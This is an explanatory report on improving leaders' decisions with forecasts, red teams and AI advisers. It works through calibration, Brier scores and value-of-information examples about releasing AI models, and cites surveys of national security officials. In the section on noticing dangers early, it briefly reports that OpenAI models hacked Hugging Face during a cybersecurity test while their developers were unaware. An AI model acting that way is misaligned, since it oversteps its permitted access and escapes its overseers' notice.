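# Improving the decisions of political leaders and executives with decision support

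## What is decision support, and what makes a decision good?

Decision support is any tool, method or adviser that helps a person with authority judge a situation and choose among options. Examples include a probability estimate in a briefing paper, a group of outsiders who criticize a plan before a government adopts it, and a chatbot that a chief executive consults. In this report, the people with authority are heads of government, ministers, senior security officials, and company executives and boards. They rarely have time to study the matters they decide, so most of what they know about a choice comes from other people.

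### How a question reaches a leader

A British minister usually receives a question as a "submission", in which civil servants explain why the minister has to decide something, set out several options with their risks and benefits, and recommend one. If the decision affects other departments, the minister takes it to the cabinet or a committee of ministers, or writes to colleagues for their agreement, according to the Institute for Government's guide *Making decisions in government*. Before the minister sees a submission, it goes through the minister's private office, a team of typically between five and 18 people for senior ministers. Its staff check the quality of the advice, summarise it and choose which papers the minister sees first, according to the institute's *Ministers' private offices*.

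Ministers make decisions at an erratic pace. Tracey Crouch, a junior minister from 2015 to 2018, recalled discussing a question in the morning and deciding it by evening. *Submissions of authority*, in Civil Service World, gives a first-hand account of submissions that circulate among officials for months without the minister's knowledge, then arrive with a demand for an immediate answer. David Davis, who ran the department for leaving the European Union, complained of receiving a five- or ten-page document topped by a two-page summary, a one-page summary and a private secretary's handwritten note. He saw this as an attempt to control what ministers know, though a kinder explanation is that nobody can read everything in a minister's box of papers. Either way, an official can shorten "probably" to "will" in any of these summaries, and a minister who reads only the top sheet won't be able to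 tell.

The President's Daily Brief provides the same service to the American president and a few senior advisers, summarizing intelligence and analysis. According to the government page *What is the PDB?*, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates the brief, with contributions from the CIA and other agencies, and some form of it has existed since 1946.

Companies have shorter routes from advice to decision. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads the reports on a new model's abilities and safeguards, judges how much risk remains and recommends whether to release it, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. That document is a safety framework, which is a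 company's published set of rules linking a model's dangerous abilities to the safeguards it must have. The rules leave plenty to discretion. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* describes deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold as partly a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, so test scores alone do not settle it.

In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, received advice through several of these channels within a few days. He told a committee of MPs that he had received a letter the day before from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models. The MP Liam Byrne published the exchange as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The Institute wrote that it was "highly uncertain" but believed AI abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to the Prime Minister's Office,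 in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham had also spoken that weekend to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. So he was advised both by officials and by people whose companies have a large commercial stake in what the government does next.

### Four kinds of decision support

A forecast assigns a probability to a possible future event. For example, officials in one survey had to estimate the chance that Russia and Ukraine would officially declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. A forecast can come from one analyst, a formula that combines many people's estimates, or a prediction market. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if the event happens, and people read the price as a probability.

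Analytical methods are procedures for working through evidence. In 2002 American intelligence analysts wrongly concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium. The tubes were for conventional rockets. Using a simple analytical method, the analysts could have listed every plausible use of the tubes and divided 100% probability among them, instead of asking only how likely it was that the tubes were for centrifuges.

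Structured debate and rehearsal expose a plan to opposition, or to an imagined crisis, before leaders make the real choice. In structured debate, a "red team" is a group assigned to attack a plan or argue the other side. When Iain Duncan Smith was Britain's work and pensions secretary, he asked a red team of outsiders to review the running of Universal Credit, a large reform of welfare payments. Rehearsal usually takes the form of a tabletop exercise, in which participants play the decision-makers while a crisis unfolds on paper.

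AI advisers are systems, mostly language models, that a leader or official can question directly. An official might ask one how likely a ceasefire is to hold for six months, and then ask for the best reasons to doubt its answer. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist whose tournaments identified unusually accurate human forecasters, said on a conference panel that AI may soon match or surpass the best of them (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). On the same panel, Juliette Kayyem, a former homeland security official, said she wanted predictive tools to help her only up to the point of decision, with a human responsible for what follows.

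These kinds of decision support overlap, since an AI model can forecast and a red team can use analytical methods. With any of them, better input may not lead to a better choice. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours says in *Improving decision making in key institutions* that little is known about how much decisions improve in practice, especially inside large institutions, when forecasting methods get better. Finding out requires a way to judge decisions by more than their outcomes.

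### A sound choice can end badly

Decision quality is how well someone made a choice given what they could have known at the time, not how the choice turned out. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) illustrates this difference with a case in which a physician decides to perform a bypass operation and the patient dies during it. The patient was a 55-year-old man with a heart condition, and the pain had forced him to stop working. A successful operation would have relieved the pain and raised his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. Even if only the survivors get the longer life, surgery offered him an average of 0.92 × 15, or 13.8, more years, compared with 10 without it.

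The patient's death doesn't change the arithmetic behind the physician's decision, but it lowered the ratings of that decision. Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to grade the quality of thinking behind this and other decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The physician's decision averaged 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Over seven matched pairs of cases, decisions were rated an average of 0.70 points higher when they succeeded. The sample was small, but every student rated both versions of each case, and many remembered and repeated their earlier answer, which should have made the gap smaller. In the wider set of experiments, participants who were asked whether outcomes should count felt that they should not.

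Outcomes can still be evidence of how good a decision was. Baron and Hershey's students knew everything the physician knew, but voters and shareholders rarely know everything a leader knew, so after a disaster they may reasonably suspect that the leader chose badly. People can also learn the odds from the outcomes of many similar decisions. But when they already know the odds, it is a mistake to let the result change their judgment of the decision.

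Poker players use the word "resulting" for the mistake of judging a decision by its outcome. The statisticians Mark Otto and MinJae Lee borrow the term in a column for Amstat News, *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026). They worry most about bad decisions that turn out well, because people learn from the success to repeat them. In one of their cases, from American duck hunting, the model that advised on hunting rules recommended another liberal season in a dry year with few ducks, partly because a heavy harvest in a poor year would be informative. The technical team went along with it to keep regulators and hunters committed to the system. Regulators further down then chose not to take their full seasons. Otto and Lee leave open whether the team's decision was good or was rescued by other people's caution. Nobody could answer that without some record of what the team knew and why it deferred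 to the model. Otto and Lee advise keeping a log, written at the time, of what people knew and when.

A log also lets a reviewer examine where a decision went wrong. *Decision Quality*, from the McCombs School of Business, lists six parts of a good decision: the right framing of the problem, feasible alternatives, reliable information, clear values and trade-offs, sound reasoning, and commitment to act. A forecast improves the information, but it does not help a minister who is considering the wrong options or has not settled what the policy is for.

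### Why researchers score many judgements together

The Alliance for Decision Education's *Defining Decision Quality* says that good decisions do not guarantee good outcomes but lead to better ones on average. But a leader decides only once whether to go to war or release a particular AI model, so there is no set of outcomes to average.

The same problem affects the judgements that go into a decision. A probability judgement is a number for how likely a claim is to be true, whether it is about the future or a present fact that nobody involved can check. Suppose a general estimates a 70% chance of winning a battle and loses. The general may have misjudged, or this may have been one of the three losses in ten that the estimate allowed for. A single outcome can refute only an estimate of 0% or 100%. The standard remedy, as the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman explains in *The World Is More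 Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), is to take all the battles in which generals estimated a 70% chance of winning and check whether they won about 70% of them.

Calibration is the match between the probabilities people state and how often the predicted events happen. Overconfidence is one failure of calibration, in which people are more certain of their judgements than their accuracy warrants. Researchers cannot rerun a war, but they can check hundreds of smaller judgements by the people who advise on wars. This is a compromise, because a good record on ordinary questions makes an adviser more credible on a rare, momentous one but proves nothing about it.

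Scoring a forecast requires numbers, which leaders often do not get. Tetlock observes that experts favour phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80%. The passages of the AI Security Institute's letter that Burnham read out may well be right, and they make the uncertainty clear, but nobody could score them because they contain no probability or date.

A base rate is how often an event happens in a group of comparable cases. If 30 of the last 100 ceasefires in similar wars lasted a year, 30% is a sensible starting estimate for the next one, before adjusting for whatever is special about it. A conditional forecast is the probability of an outcome if someone takes a given action or a given event occurs, for example the probability of a ceasefire if allies keep sending weapons, or if they stop. Leaders mostly need to know how those two probabilities compare.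 The comparison is hard to score because the allies will do only one of these things, so the forecast for the other can't be checked against an outcome.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of claims, $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave claim $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

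An adviser might assign a 90% probability to each of 100 claims, of which 60 are true. Each true claim leaves a gap of 0.1, which squares to 0.01, and each false claim leaves a gap of 0.9, which squares to 0.81. The table compares the adviser's score with the scores for saying 60% or 50% every time.

| Probability given to every claim | Sum for the 60 true claims | Sum for the 40 false claims | Brier score |
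|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 | 40 × 0.81 = 32.4 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 60 × 0.16 = 9.6 | 40 × 0.36 = 14.4 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 60 × 0.25 = 15.0 | 40 × 0.25 = 10.0 | 0.25 |

The adviser did know something, since more than half of the claims were true. Saying 60% for each claim would have scored slightly better than saying 50%, which expresses complete ignorance, but saying 90% scored much worse. When 60% of claims come true, any stated probability above 70% scores worse than 50% would. Overconfidence can therefore cancel real knowledge, and Friedman found that it essentially did among national security officials.

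Good forecasting requires resolution as well as calibration. Resolution is the ability to separate what will happen from what will not. An adviser who gives each of 100 claims a 60% chance of being true is perfectly calibrated when 60 of them are true, but the forecasts don't show which claims are more likely. Suppose a colleague sorts the same claims into two piles of 50, gives one pile 80% and the other 40%, and finds 40 true claims in the first and 20 in the second. The colleague is just as well calibrated but has a better Brier score, 0.20 compared with the adviser's 0.24, where lower is better.

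An adviser's overconfidence can reverse a decision. An operation that gains one unit if an intelligence claim is true and loses four if it is false is worth ordering only when the claim is more than 80% likely. If the adviser says 90%, the leader expects to gain half a unit. But if only 60% of the claims the adviser rates at 90% turn out to be true, the leader should expect to lose one unit.

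## How could better decisions by leaders make powerful technology safer?

Better decisions can make a technology safer only if the danger depends on what people decide. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, and he rejects the view some people hold that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. These choices include which safeguards a company puts on a model, how it tests them, and whether it holds the model back when something looks wrong. Amodei's view is convenient for the head of an AI company, but critics who want the companies to stop share its premise, since stopping is also a choice.

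Leaders could choose better in five ways. They could notice dangers earlier, pick more effective safeguards, prepare responses in advance, avoid gambles based on false certainty, and build a shared understanding of the danger with their rivals as a basis for agreement. For any of these to happen, the information has to exist and reach the leader, the leader has to believe it and choose differently because of it, and other people have to carry out the choice.

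A chain like this breaks easily. If each of the five links holds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain holds only 33% of the time. Strengthening a good link also does little while another is weak. Suppose four links each hold 90% of the time, but leaders believe only 20% of the warnings they get. The chain then holds 13% of the time. Perfect forecasts would raise that to 15%, but getting leaders to believe 40% of warnings would double it to 26%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why more accurate forecasts can do little to reduce the danger.

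### Noticing a danger earlier

A leader who learns of a danger early has more options, and easier ones. At an AI company, someone has to watch the models closely enough to see a problem, get the news through several layers of managers, and convince an executive to interrupt current work. Engineers then have to fix the problem.

OpenAI trained models for months while the models had access to what was in effect a shared message board. The blogger thezvi recounts in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the company found out only after its models had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. During those months, no forecast or debate could have helped the executives decide what to do about the message board, because they didn't know about it. Better judgement could have helped only beforehand, by leading them to pay for closer monitoring.

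Other warnings reach leaders but have little effect. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* notes that institutions ignored climate scientists for decades and responded ineffectively to early warnings about COVID-19. 80,000 Hours' older article on institutions points out that the United States also went without reliable rapid COVID tests for much longer than comparable countries. That looks more like a failure to get something done than a failure to see that tests would be useful.

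Forecasts about AI sometimes reach senior political leaders. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). His reading it does not show that he believed it or that it changed anything the government did.

### Choosing among safeguards

A leader who accepts that a danger is real still has to decide what to do about it, and measures that sound similar can have very different effects. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. It also committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model (one among the most capable) in its own AI research. Amodei proposed that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

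In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project compared how long these measures would delay advances in AI. According to Lifland, the six-week delay would put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic applied it to every new model, would put off the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For the 60- to 90-day wait, those delays would be about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively.

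Even the longer wait achieves little because, while a new model sits unused, researchers keep working with the best one already in service, which is only slightly behind (Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that the world would gain about a year if companies could spend no more than 15% of their computing power on making models more capable. They add that a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to set up something more durable.

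These estimates are less independent than they look, because Larsen and Dean published theirs through the AI Futures Project, and Gould and Bostock ran that group's model. Lifland's figures are also the midpoints of wide ranges. Safeguards can do more than add time. Amodei's stated reasons for the six-week delay were better security and better alignment (making the model's behaviour match what its developers intend). But he had also written that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. For a leader who wants a year, the choice between a waiting period and a cap on computing matters a great deal, and the leader needs more than good intentions to tell which one works.

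### Preparing a response in advance

Preparation helps even when nobody can predict when a danger will arrive. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Meanwhile, within four years, AI models went from barely producing a sensible line of code to doing most of the programming at the big AI companies. 80,000 Hours expects that leaders may have only months to make decisions that once took years.

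The same organisation gives COVID-19 vaccines as an example of how long it can take to produce a response that is already possible. Scientists had proved the underlying mRNA technology by the mid-2000s, but the vaccines arrived only in late 2020, almost a year into the pandemic.

Preparing for a crisis can be worthwhile even if leaders think it is unlikely. If a plan costs $1 million to draw up and would cut the damage from a crisis from $100 million to $40 million, it is worth having whenever the chance of the crisis is above 1.7%. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government for this kind of preparation. Their open letter, quoted in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), requested support for an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".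 A request for the ability to slow down is easier to agree to than a request to slow down.

Funding the plan and using it are the weak points. Somebody has to identify the crises worth preparing for, a leader has to spend money without visible results that year, and officials have to keep the plan usable until it is needed, perhaps under a different leader who has never read it. Researchers have studied past international crises to see whether a sounder decision process is associated with better outcomes.

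### Avoiding gambles born of false certainty

An overconfident adviser can make a bad gamble look like a good one, as with the military operation that was worth ordering only if an intelligence claim was more than 80% likely. A leader who is falsely certain also sees no reason to check the facts before deciding. The value of information measures what is lost by not checking. It is how much learning a fact before choosing is expected to improve the decision.

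Suppose a leader can release an AI model now or delay it. There is a 10% chance that the model has a serious flaw, which would cause a loss of 100 if the model were released. A delay causes a loss of 5 and gives the engineers time to find and fix any flaw. Releasing it now therefore has an expected loss of 10 (10% of 100), compared with a certain loss of 5 from delaying. Without more information, the leader should delay.

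Now add a test that catches 80% of flaws but also raises a false alarm for 20% of sound models. For every 100 models like this one, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed models | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Sound models | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

The best policy is to delay after an alarm and release otherwise. The leader pays 5 for a delay in 26% of cases and loses 100 in the 2% of cases where the test misses a flaw:

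$$0.26 \times 5 + 0.02 \times 100 = 3.3$$

The test cuts the expected loss from 5 to 3.3, so it is worth 1.7. A perfect test would be worth 4.5, because the leader would delay only the flawed models, which would cut the expected loss to 0.5.

The gain comes from releasing more often. The leader delays every model without the test but releases 74 in 100 with it, including 2 flawed ones that would otherwise have been held back. A better decision is therefore not always a safer one, and a leader who puts the harm from a flaw far above 100 should keep delaying. The test does improve safety if the leader would otherwise have released everything, because it reduces the number of flawed models released from 10 in 100 to 2.

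But it does nothing for a leader who wrongly puts the chance of a flaw at 1%. After an alarm, this leader's estimate rises to

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.8}{0.01 \times 0.8 + 0.99 \times 0.2} \approx 3.9\%$$

After the alarm, the leader almost quadruples the estimated chance of losing 100, to 3.9%. That is an expected loss of 3.9, still less than the 5 lost by delaying. So the leader releases the model despite the alarm, and the true expected loss is 10, the same as if there had been no test.

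With these costs, the test can change a leader's decision only if their starting estimate is between about 1.3% and 17%. Whatever the result, a leader with a lower estimate will release and one with a higher estimate will delay. A better test can make up for some bad judgement. If false alarms fell from 20% to 15%, an alarm would raise the estimate of the leader who started at 1% to just over 5%, which is enough to justify a delay. A leader who started at 0.5% would still release despite the alarm.

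In practice, leaders seldom state a starting estimate. Amodei believes AI can be built safely and writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) and wants a pause as soon as possible. Anthropic's promise protects the public only if evidence can change its belief. Without probabilities, it is hard to tell what evidence would oblige Anthropic to stop, or how far apart Amodei and Lifland are.

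### Giving rivals a shared picture

The example so far assumes that a delay averts the whole loss. It won't if a competitor is about to release a model with the same flaw. Suppose that delaying averts only 30 of the 100. A leader who delays then loses 5 for certain and still faces a 10% chance of losing 70, for an expected loss of 12. Releasing has an expected loss of 10, so even a perfectly calibrated leader would release.

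The test is still useful here, but less so. After an alarm, the chance of a flaw is about 31%. Since a delay prevents a loss of 30 if there is a flaw, it then reduces the expected loss by slightly more than 9, while the delay itself adds a loss of 5. The leader should therefore delay after an alarm and release otherwise. The table gives the expected loss for a leader who correctly puts the initial chance of a flaw at 10%, with and without a test, and with and without rivals who delay whenever the leader does.

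| | Rivals release regardless | Rivals delay too |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 10 | 5 |
| Test | 8.9 | 3.3 |

On these numbers, coordination alone does far more good than a test alone. Good judgement adds some benefit in both columns, but it cannot replace an agreement with competitors.

AI companies are close enough together for this to matter. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A delay by one company alone still prevents losses specific to that company. For example, if thieves could steal Anthropic's model because of poor security, improving that security would prevent the theft whatever its competitors do.

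Whether agreeing about the danger is enough to make rivals delay depends on what each gains by releasing alone. In the example, each leader would delay if they could count on the other to do the same, and would release otherwise. The two leaders mainly need to know that they see the same risk and that each will act on it. But if releasing alone also wins a market worth more than 5, each does better by releasing even if the other delays. They then need a way to hold each other to a promise to delay, even if they agree completely about the flaw.

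The political scientist James Fearon makes a similar distinction about war. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of his argument, leaders often fight even though a settlement would leave everyone better off, because they have trouble sharing information or making commitments that others can rely on. Forecasts and joint analysis help leaders share information, but they do much less to make commitments reliable.

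The United States and China have taken a first step toward sharing information about AI. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that their presidents ended a September 2026 summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement. But the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Economic officials had earlier discussed early warnings of potential threats, according to *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, from Hürriyet Daily News. Leaders can use such a channel to warn each other, but it is difficult to believe a warning from a rival who would gain if the recipient slowed down.

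Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous lines of research. Because the parties do not trust each other, the proposal relies heavily on verification, so that each can check that the others are complying.

### The case for this work

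80,000 Hours argues that a few government agencies and companies have an outsized role in managing the largest risks, so even small improvements in how they reason could matter a great deal. It says the same improvements would help with AI, pandemics, climate change and war. The organisation guessed that only about 100 to 1,000 people worked full-time on the kinds of improvement it found most exciting, and it recommended the field as possibly among the best ways to improve the long-term future.

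80,000 Hours also had serious doubts in an assessment it updated in March 2023. The people it consulted disagreed a lot about what to work on. Forecasters had mostly proved themselves on well-defined questions about the near future, and nobody had shown that they could do much better than chance on vaguer questions several years ahead, such as when AI will transform the economy. Many choices about powerful technology depend on questions like these, so the information leaders need may not exist. Even when good methods are available, institutions resist practices that take effort now and promise only abstract benefits later. The organisation called the problem "moderately tractable" and suggested that overcoming bureaucratic barriers might matter more than inventing better techniques.

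Another of its doubts was that companies should already be paying for anything that improves decisions, yet prediction markets were not mainstream. It suggested that American gambling law may have been partly to blame. Prediction markets have since become mainstream. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, an essay at the centre of a 2026 dispute over whether donors should keep funding forecasting, reports that Kalshi and Polymarket each trade tens of billions of dollars a month, but that the boom has mainly produced odds on basketball players and the price of bitcoin. So commercial demand evidently does not guarantee forecasts on the questions that ministers face.

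80,000 Hours later made a narrower case for AI tools that help people forecast, check facts, negotiate and verify agreements. It suggested that a few hundred thoughtful and entrepreneurial people should work on these tools, and hoped they would be in use before the most dangerous AI systems arrive. As of 2026, it lists "AI-enhanced decision making" on its website among its emerging priorities, separately from core problems such as AI systems that seek power.

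### Do leaders fail through error or through incentives?

All of this applies only if leaders choose badly because they misjudge the situation. They may instead understand the danger and accept it because most of the harm would fall on other people. For example, a leader might correctly put the chance of a flaw at 10% but personally bear only a tenth of the damage, and so lose 10 from a flaw instead of 100. After an alarm, the chance is 31% and the leader's expected loss from releasing the model is 3.1. That is still less than the loss of 5 from a delay, so the leader releases the model despite having accurate beliefs.

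An outsider who sees only the release cannot tell whether the leader mistakenly put the chance of a flaw at 1% or went ahead because someone else would pay for the damage. Better estimates would help the mistaken leader, if the test for flaws is accurate, but would not change the other leader's decision. Liability or regulation would, by making the flaw more expensive for that leader.

80,000 Hours accepts much of this, and counts corporate governance and institutional incentives as part of improving decisions. It also suggests showing leaders that a technique helps them meet objectives they already have. This is good advice for getting a technique adopted, but it doesn't change those objectives.

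Incentives do not always favour haste. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top": job candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its November delay. Amodei has an obvious interest in the first story, and one rise in the share price after a delay of a few weeks is weak evidence of how investors would treat a delay of a year. Still, a leader who assumes that the market will punish any caution may be mistaken, and decision support can correct mistakes of that kind.

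### Could better judgement make things worse?

Better judgement makes people more effective at whatever they are trying to do, including harming others. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that a group with superior forecasting or negotiating tools could gain an illegitimate advantage over everyone else and, in an extreme case, seize power. But it argues that truly malicious actors are uncommon, and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding a situation, not foreseeing the consequences, or failing to find a solution that is less harmful to everyone. It also wants the tools to be widely available, so that no single group has them to itself.

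The reply about malice doesn't cover ordinary self-interest, which can make accurate advice harmful even when nobody is malicious. Suppose the leader who bears a tenth of the damage is badly frightened and puts the chance of a flaw at 60%. The leader's own expected loss from releasing the model is 6, more than the cost of a delay, so the company delays the release. An adviser then correctly lowers the estimate to 10%. The leader's expected loss falls to 1, the company releases the model, and the expected loss to society rises from 5 to 10.

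If leaders mostly underestimate dangers, accurate advice will usually make them more careful, but if they are often too frightened, it will sometimes remove a fear that was usefully restraining them. In either case, there is a good argument for choosing whom to help, because an institution is a safer client when its leaders answer for the damage they cause. There is also an argument for choosing tools that are hard to turn against others. A system for verifying compliance with a treaty is useful mainly to parties who want the treaty to hold, whereas a better forecast of a rival's next move is as useful to an aggressor as to anyone else.

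Another danger is that an AI system built to be excellent at forecasting might also be better at planning. 80,000 Hours counts planning among the more dangerous abilities, so it suggests favouring lower-risk products such as fact-checkers. Work on AI decision-support tools could also add to the hype that draws money into AI, though 80,000 Hours thinks this effect would be very small compared with the billions that investors are already spending.

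### Would direct work on the danger do more?

Someone worried about one particular danger could work on it directly instead of trying to improve leaders' decisions about it. 80,000 Hours gives the example of climate change. A researcher might discover how to reduce people's bias towards immediate problems and still find it very hard to use the discovery to lower emissions. Developing clean technology would probably achieve more.

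The release example suggests that direct safety work helps more than information when leaders won't listen, but less when they will. Suppose safety engineers halve the chance of a flaw, from 10% to 5%. If an overconfident leader releases everything, the true expected loss falls from 10 to 5, and the engineers don't have to persuade the leader of anything. A well-calibrated leader without a test gains nothing on average, because that leader was already delaying, at a loss of 5, and releasing would now carry the same expected loss. The test alone would reduce that leader's expected loss to 3.3, and the test and the engineering together would reduce it to about 2.2.

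The main advantage of improving decisions is that a method that works can be used on many problems, including ones nobody has thought of yet. The drawback is that it is harder to aim at the problem that matters most. Sometimes, though, improving decisions is also a direct way to address a specific risk. If a safeguard exists and a company's leaders will not adopt it, changing how they decide may be the only way to reduce the risk. 80,000 Hours also points out that designing corporate governance so that companies with dangerous technology can cooperate would improve decisions and may be one of the best direct ways to reduce catastrophic risks from AI.

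## How well do leaders and their officials judge uncertainty?

An adviser who claims too much certainty can make a losing gamble look worth taking, and a leader who starts out too sure will ignore a good test. The harm depends on how well officials and executives judge uncertainty, and studies disagree about how well they do. Military officers and civilian officials who answered a quick survey were badly overconfident, while Canadian intelligence analysts who wrote reports for their government were underconfident.

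### A survey of 1,894 officials

The largest public collection of such judgements is in Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*. Between 2015 and 2023, Friedman surveyed 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners who were studying at the US National War College, the NATO Defense College, the Canadian Forces College or the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School. Officers normally have to take a degree at such a college when they reach the rank of colonel. About a quarter of the participants were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. In most cohorts more than 90% of the students took part, so the results do not come only from officials who were keen to be surveyed.

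Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements were about the present, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. These had definite answers, but most officials didn't know them. A smaller number of statements were predictions. The officials made 63,130 judgements in all.

Of the statements that officials rated 90% likely to be true, 57% were true, compared with 32% of those they rated 10% likely. A leader who heard these two ratings would think the claims' chances of being true differed by 80 percentage points, when the real difference was 25. Even when officials expressed complete certainty by answering 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

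A little algebra separates what the officials knew from what their overconfidence cost them. If someone gives a set of claims the probability $p$, and a share $q$ of them are true, their average Brier score on those claims is

$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The first term is the score they would have earned by stating the correct figure, $q$, and the second is the penalty for stating $p$ instead. The claims rated 90% therefore scored 0.245 + 0.109, or 0.354, far worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%. Even without the penalty they would have scored 0.245, barely better than 0.25, so these officials' near-certainty that something was true was very little guide to whether it was. Their low estimates were more informative. Claims rated 10% scored 0.266, and would have scored 0.218 without the penalty.

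Across all questions, the average official scored 0.280, and 68% of officials did worse than 0.25. One in six did worse than they would have, on average, by picking probabilities at random. 96% of officials would have scored better by being less certain of every answer.

Friedman checked whether the survey's format had produced the overconfidence. Some officials answered not with numbers but with the terms that American intelligence agencies recommend, and 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. The overconfidence was, if anything, greater on questions that asked for predictions, though that may be because those questions were harder.

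Officials also tended to overestimate the chance that the statement they were given was true. In some cohorts, half the officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance of the reverse. The two groups' average answers should add up to about 100%. Across 280 questions of this type, they added up to 110% on average, and the total exceeded 100% for 244 of them. Friedman calls this a bias towards false positives, a tendency to accept untrue claims. It suggests that a minister who asks how likely a plan is to work will get a slightly more optimistic answer than one who asks how likely it is to fail. The effect is about five percentage points per question, so it explains only a small part of the gap between 90% and 57%.

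### A two-minute briefing

Friedman also ran an experiment in which 689 randomly selected officials began the survey with a short briefing and 643 others did not. Officials learned from the briefing that earlier groups had been overconfident and that almost all of them would have scored better with less certainty. It included a graph of those groups' results. Officials spent an average of two minutes on the briefing. Those who saw it then scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who did not.

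That is a good result for a two-minute briefing, and because officials were randomly assigned to read it, the difference is unlikely to reflect who was better informed. But 0.274 is still worse than the score from always answering 50%. The briefing closed about two-fifths of the gap between that score and the untrained officials' score.

Friedman attributes 91% of the gain to added caution. The officials' answers averaged 28 percentage points from 50% without the briefing and 23 points with it, but the briefing hardly improved their ability to tell true statements from false ones. A leader still benefits from hearing "70%" instead of "90%" when the right figure is 57%, but the briefing would not help the leader work out which claims to believe. It also helps only people who are too sure of themselves. An analyst who was already too cautious would do worse by following the same advice.

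Nobody knows how long the effect lasts, because each official took the survey only once. They had just read that caution earns a better score, so they may have adjusted their answers for the next twenty minutes and then gone back to writing memos as before. Friedman recognises that some training may only prime people for the immediate task, and suggests repeated surveys to test this. He also notes that students at a college may be more open to correction than officials in their regular jobs. The colleges liked the exercise enough to add it to their core courses, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials*. Psychologists have tested longer courses on volunteer forecasters, with more follow-up.

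### Forecasts in real intelligence reports

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined judgements that analysts had made as part of their jobs, rather than survey answers, which have no consequences if they are wrong. The 1,514 forecasts came from reports on the Middle East and Africa that 15 analysts wrote for the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit between 2005 and 2011. One typical forecast gave a one in ten chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Experts from outside the unit then established what had happened.

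The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074. This score breaks down much as the officials' did. Someone who gave every event the same probability, equal to the share of all the events that happened, would have scored 0.240. The analysts' ability to separate events that happened from events that didn't lowered this by 0.182, and their calibration errors raised it by only 0.016.

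Those errors arose mostly because the analysts were underconfident, by about eight percentage points overall and by more on difficult questions and on questions that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes devised a correction that moved the estimates closer to 0% or 100%, so that 75% became 90% and 90% became 100%. It cut the typical calibration error from about 13 points to under 5, but they fitted and tested it on the same forecasts, which makes it look more accurate than it would be on new ones.

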